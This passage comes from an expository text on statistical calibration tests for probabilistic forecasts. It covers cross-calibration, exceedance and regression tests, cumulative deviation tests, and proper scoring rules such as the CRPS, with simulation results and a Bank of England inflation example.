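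With ten outcomes, however, the extended test rejected the true distribution in 32 or 65 per cent of series, depending on how strongly successive outcomes were correlated, so its standard critical values are unusable at that sample size. Taylor also doesn't claim that the extended test is impossible to game.

### Testing against other information

The extended test checks whether something known before the outcome, here the median, helps to predict the PIT value. Strähl and Ziegel (2017), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, apply the same idea to rival forecasters. A forecaster is *cross-calibrated* if the PIT values are uniform whatever the other forecasters predicted. If the condition also covers the forecaster's own forecasts, it is at least as strong as auto-calibration. The climatological forecaster is not cross-calibrated when a rival knows μ, because a high μ predicts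 a high PIT value.

They propose two tests. The *exceedance test* takes a set of percentiles and, for each one, uses a logistic regression to check whether the forecasts predict when the outcome falls below it. Simulation then corrects for testing many percentiles at once. The *regression test* checks whether the parameters of the forecasts predict the normal scores, and runs an Anderson-Darling test on what is left over. These are the percentages that each test rejected in 10,000 simulations:

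| Forecaster | Information used | Exceedance test, n = 50 | Regression test, n = 20 | Regression test, n = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | μ | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Climatological | μ | over 99 | 88 | 100 |
| Unfocused | Own forecast only | 17 | | |
| Unfocused | μ and τ | 64 | 24 | 73 |

Strähl and Ziegel conclude that the regression test is much better than the exceedance test at detecting that the unfocused forecaster isn't calibrated with respect to its own forecasts, with 73 per cent power compared with 17 per cent. But the regression test uses μ and τ separately, and they can't be worked out from the forecast distribution, since μ = 0 with an upward shift gives the same mixture as μ = 1 with a downward shift. When the exceedance test also has the ideal forecast, from which μ can be worked out, its power rises to 64 per cent.

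Conditional tests can miss errors too. In another simulation, the variance of the outcomes changed each time. One forecaster knew the variance, and the other issued a t distribution that was right on average. The linear regression rejected the second forecaster 9 per cent of the time with 20 outcomes and 14 per cent with 5,000, because knowing the variance doesn't help predict whether the next PIT value will be high or low. The exceedance test's power rose from 16 per cent with 50 outcomes to 53 per cent with 200.

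Strähl and Ziegel also tested the Bank of England's forecasts of inflation one quarter ahead. For 45 forecasts of the RPIX price index between 1993 and 2004, the regression test gave a p-value of 0.68 for uniformity alone and 0.02 when it also included the parameters of the Bank's forecasts. Using the exceedance test, they traced the problem to the lowest 5 per cent of the distribution, a region so small that they considered the forecasts close to auto-calibrated.

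### Cumulative deviations

A regression can miss errors that don't follow its chosen form. *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (Bröcker, 2022) describes a test that doesn't require choosing a form. It checks a single number from each forecast, such as the mean, a percentile or the probability of an event. For means, the tester sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest, adds up the errors (outcome minus forecast) in that order, and divides the running total by the square root of the sum of the squared errors. If the forecasts are calibrated, this scaled total behaves like a random walk. The test statistic is the scaled total's greatest distance from zero, and in large samples the 5 per cent critical value is 2.24.

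The unfocused forecaster's low forecasts are too low and its high forecasts are too high, so the running total tends to climb until the forecasts reach zero and then fall. The average peak reaches 2.24 with about 690 outcomes, whereas a uniformity test could not detect this error with any number of outcomes.

Bröcker proved that, with enough outcomes, the cumulative test will detect any dependence of the average error on the forecast. He compared it with a regression on the forecast, using 91 to 728 simulated outcomes. When he distorted forecasts of the mean in a way that no straight line could correct, the regression had almost no power, while the cumulative test's power grew with the sample size. For yes-or-no events with a different distortion, the regression was better, especially in small samples.

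The test checks only one feature of the distribution at a time. It also requires each forecaster to know the previous outcome before issuing the next forecast. For overlapping forecasts, Bröcker suggests the Bonferroni method.

### The cost of each condition

The simplest conditional test sorts the outcomes into groups and tests each group separately. If the ten temperature forecasts are split into the five warmest and the five coldest, each group must be tested at the 2.5 per cent level to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent. D must then exceed about 0.61 in one of the groups, compared with 0.41 for all ten together.

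Splitting the data helps only if it separates errors that would otherwise cancel. If a tester knew which way the unfocused forecast had shifted each day and split the outcomes by direction, the true gap between the distribution of PIT values and the uniform distribution would be 0.19 in each group. The critical value of D would fall to 0.19 at about 60 outcomes per group, or 120 in total. A split by day of the week would leave the PIT values uniform in all seven groups, and each test would have only about a seventh of the data.

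The number of groups grows quickly with the number of conditions. The preprint of Strähl and Ziegel's paper, *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015), simulates an earlier test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart for yes-or-no events. Two forecasters each choose one of five probability ranges for each event, which makes 25 combinations. A forecaster passes only if the event's frequency lies within the stated range for every combination that occurs. A forecaster who always chose the right range passed 11 per cent of the time after 10,000 events and 85 per cent after a million. Such a forecaster can fail partly because the test makes no allowance for chance variation, and partly because some combinations are so rare that they collect very few outcomes.

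Regression uses the data more efficiently than grouping because it assumes that the error changes smoothly with the forecast. It can miss errors that don't fit that assumption, as Bröcker showed in simulations.

### Proper scoring rules

Gneiting and colleagues recommend using scoring rules alongside calibration checks. A scoring rule gives each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. The log score fits this definition once its sign is reversed. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) is

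CRPS = ∫ [F(y) − 1(outcome ≤ y)]² dy,

where 1(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. It is in the same units as the outcome, and for a forecast of a single value it equals the absolute error. These are the average scores in their simulation, where lower is better:

| Forecaster | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 1.53 | 0.63 |
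| Climatological | 1.75 | 0.78 |

Both scores separate forecasters that the PIT histograms could not, and they do so with few outcomes. It typically takes about nine outcomes to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 for the ideal forecaster against the climatological one, and about 27 against the unfocused one. In Taylor's simulations, the rigged forecasts had a CRPS of about 7.6, compared with 0.56 for the true distribution.

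But a score also depends on how informative the forecasts are. The climatological forecaster comes last even though it is auto-calibrated, and the miscalibrated unfocused forecaster does better because its forecasts use μ. Strähl and Ziegel break the expected score into three parts: the uncertainty of the outcome, minus a reward for information, plus a penalty for miscalibration. A tester who sees only the total can't tell a sharp, miscalibrated forecaster from a vague, calibrated one. An average CRPS of 0.78 means little without a rival's score on the same outcomes, and two proper scores may rank the same forecasters differently. The ranking is certain only if one forecaster is cross-calibrated against all of them, itself included, since that forecaster has the best expected score under every proper score.

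Knüppel and colleagues test calibration by comparing the score a forecast receives with the score it would receive on average if it were correct. Forecasts that are too narrow score worse than this on average. The test also works when each forecast covers several quantities at once, where the ordinary PIT value isn't uniform even for a correct forecast.

However, the unfocused forecaster also passes this test when the test uses the log score. The two halves of the mixture are mirror images, so an outcome drawn from N(μ, 1) has the same distribution of log scores as one drawn from the whole mixture. The actual score therefore matches the expected score on average, at every sample size.
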